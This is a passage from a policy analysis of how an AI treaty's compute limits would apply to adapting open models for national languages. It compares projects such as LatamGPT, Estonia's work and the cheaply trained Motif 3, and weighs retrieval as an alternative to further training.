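But a ban on any clear gain would be too strict. Estonia's training raised Apertus's general knowledge score, but the score remained below that of the Llama model that anyone could download. A more sensible test would be to compare the finished model with the strongest open-weight model from before the treaty. A national project could then improve a weak base to that level and make its model the best in the local language. This would fit MIRI's advice to stay below today's frontier. The test would matter most for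 projects that start from the strongest base, as the Finnish and Estonian results suggest they should.

The best rule would probably combine a limit on computation with testing. An agency could add up all the computation that developers put into a model after the treaty began, and ban training that takes the total above some limit. Below that limit, it would test every run large enough to need a report. With a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, as in the draft's rule for new models, LatamGPT and the run on DeepSeek-V3 could go ahead if they passed the tests, but Colosseum could not. Adaptation and new training would then have the same limit, so Chile would no longer have a reason to start from scratch.

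A limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would allow a lot of additional training on the strongest open models, so the tests would have to catch what a lower limit would have prevented. An agency that didn't trust its tests could set the limit at $3\times10^{23}$, which would still allow both of those runs. Neither limit would cover a team that improved its model by adding another model's parameters, as Estonia did with its chat vector, so the agency would need to test combined models too.

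### What would states give up under a strict rule?

If a treaty banned almost all further training of existing models, states could still download open models, run them on their own machines and keep citizens' data within their borders. They could also use retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and puts them in the model's prompt. Scher and colleagues leave prompting out of their restrictions on AI methods because it doesn't change the model's parameters, and they would presumably leave out retrieval for the same reason.

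They would lose the ability to change the model itself, which matters most where existing models are weak. Estonia's training raised Llama's average score on Estonian tests by more than 15 points, and a collection of documents probably could not do the same for a model that reads and writes the language badly. A government would also lose some of its staff's training experience, and might have to accept a foreign developer's choices about tone, history and what the model refuses to discuss.

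Kan and colleagues make a broader case for national models, based on access. They cite the suspension of Fable and say open licences are becoming more restrictive. For instance, a business that earns more than $20 million a year from providing access to models must negotiate with the Chinese company Moonshot before offering Kimi K3. They also doubt that companies will keep publishing their best models, and conclude that only a country that pretrains its own model on its own chips is fully protected. If they are right, a ban on adaptation would take away only a partial solution, though it is the only one many countries can afford.

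Araujo argues in *Local Knowledge at a Price* that Latin America may not need to train a model. Any model's weights will be out of date within months, he says, while a good regional dataset stays useful and can improve every model. Developers could train on it, or users could supply it through retrieval, examples in the prompt or a tool that an AI agent calls when it needs cultural knowledge.

Araujo's results on CHOCLO, the regional knowledge test, give this argument some support. LatamGPT beat Llama by 2.7 points on easy questions, 1.6 on intermediate ones and 1.3 on hard ones. If hard questions tend to concern facts that are rare on the web, a large regional collection should have helped most with those. A search over the same collection might find such facts more reliably than a model trained on them once could recall them. But this is still a guess, because Araujo doesn't report a test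 of retrieval on CHOCLO. The test would be easy to run with Gemma, which scored 31.3 without retrieval.

The argument is also strongest for Spanish, which all the leading models already handle well. Some institutions that let Chile train on their collections may not allow anyone to republish the text or show passages to users.

Araujo's point about outdated weights assumes that developers keep releasing better models, and he had no reason to consider a treaty that would stop them. Under such a treaty, an adapted model could stay useful for many years, and a government could no longer wait for a new Gemma release to handle Ukrainian better. Large developers would also have little opportunity to train on a shared dataset. Retrieval would still work, and would become more important as the models' knowledge aged. It might be enough for languages that models already handle well, but a strict rule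 could preserve today's gap in Amharic for as long as the treaty lasted.

### What a cheap new model does to the rule

Some states could instead train a good model from scratch, which has become surprisingly cheap. In September 2026, Kan and colleagues claimed in the newsletter SemiAnalysis that Motif Technologies, the small Korean startup that lost in the August round of the national contest, had trained Motif 3 for about $15 million of computing, including experiments. They describe it as the best open model from outside China, well ahead of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The company had raised $17 million and had access to 768 of NVIDIA's B200 chips.

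The price is plausible. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* page gives 13.2 billion active parameters, out of 314 billion, and about 12.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, pretraining took

$$6 \times (13.2\times10^{9}) \times (12.5\times10^{12}) = 9.9\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

MIRI estimates that $10^{24}$ FLOP costs around a million dollars. Even if Motif paid several times that for its main run, most of the $15 million would have gone to experiments, later training and inefficiency.

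A rule that restricted only adaptation would therefore do little to stop a state with $15 million to spend. That state could train a model from scratch and get a stronger one than LatamGPT. The rule would mainly restrict countries like Chile, whose whole project cost $550,000, and languages with too little text to train a model from scratch.

New models can also serve as bases for further training. Motif Technologies has published a version of its model without any post-training, which it offers for continued pretraining on its *Motif 3 Base* page. Because the model uses so few parameters per token, a country could train it on LatamGPT's 300 billion tokens for $2.4\times10^{22}$ FLOP, about a fifth of what Chile used. The country could train it on more than 1.2 trillion tokens before reaching $10^{23}$ FLOP. Needing so little compute would greatly help honest language projects, but it would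 help anyone disguising a general capability run as a language project just as much.

The larger problem is that Motif 3's pretraining used just under MIRI's compute limit for new models. MIRI chose that limit, $10^{24}$ FLOP, in 2025, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. A year later, Motif apparently used about that much to beat the best American open models. Counting differently could put Motif slightly over the limit, but the next company will probably need less compute to do the same. To keep capabilities from rising, an agency would have to lower the limit for new models as methods improved, and test those models against the same ceiling as the adapted ones.
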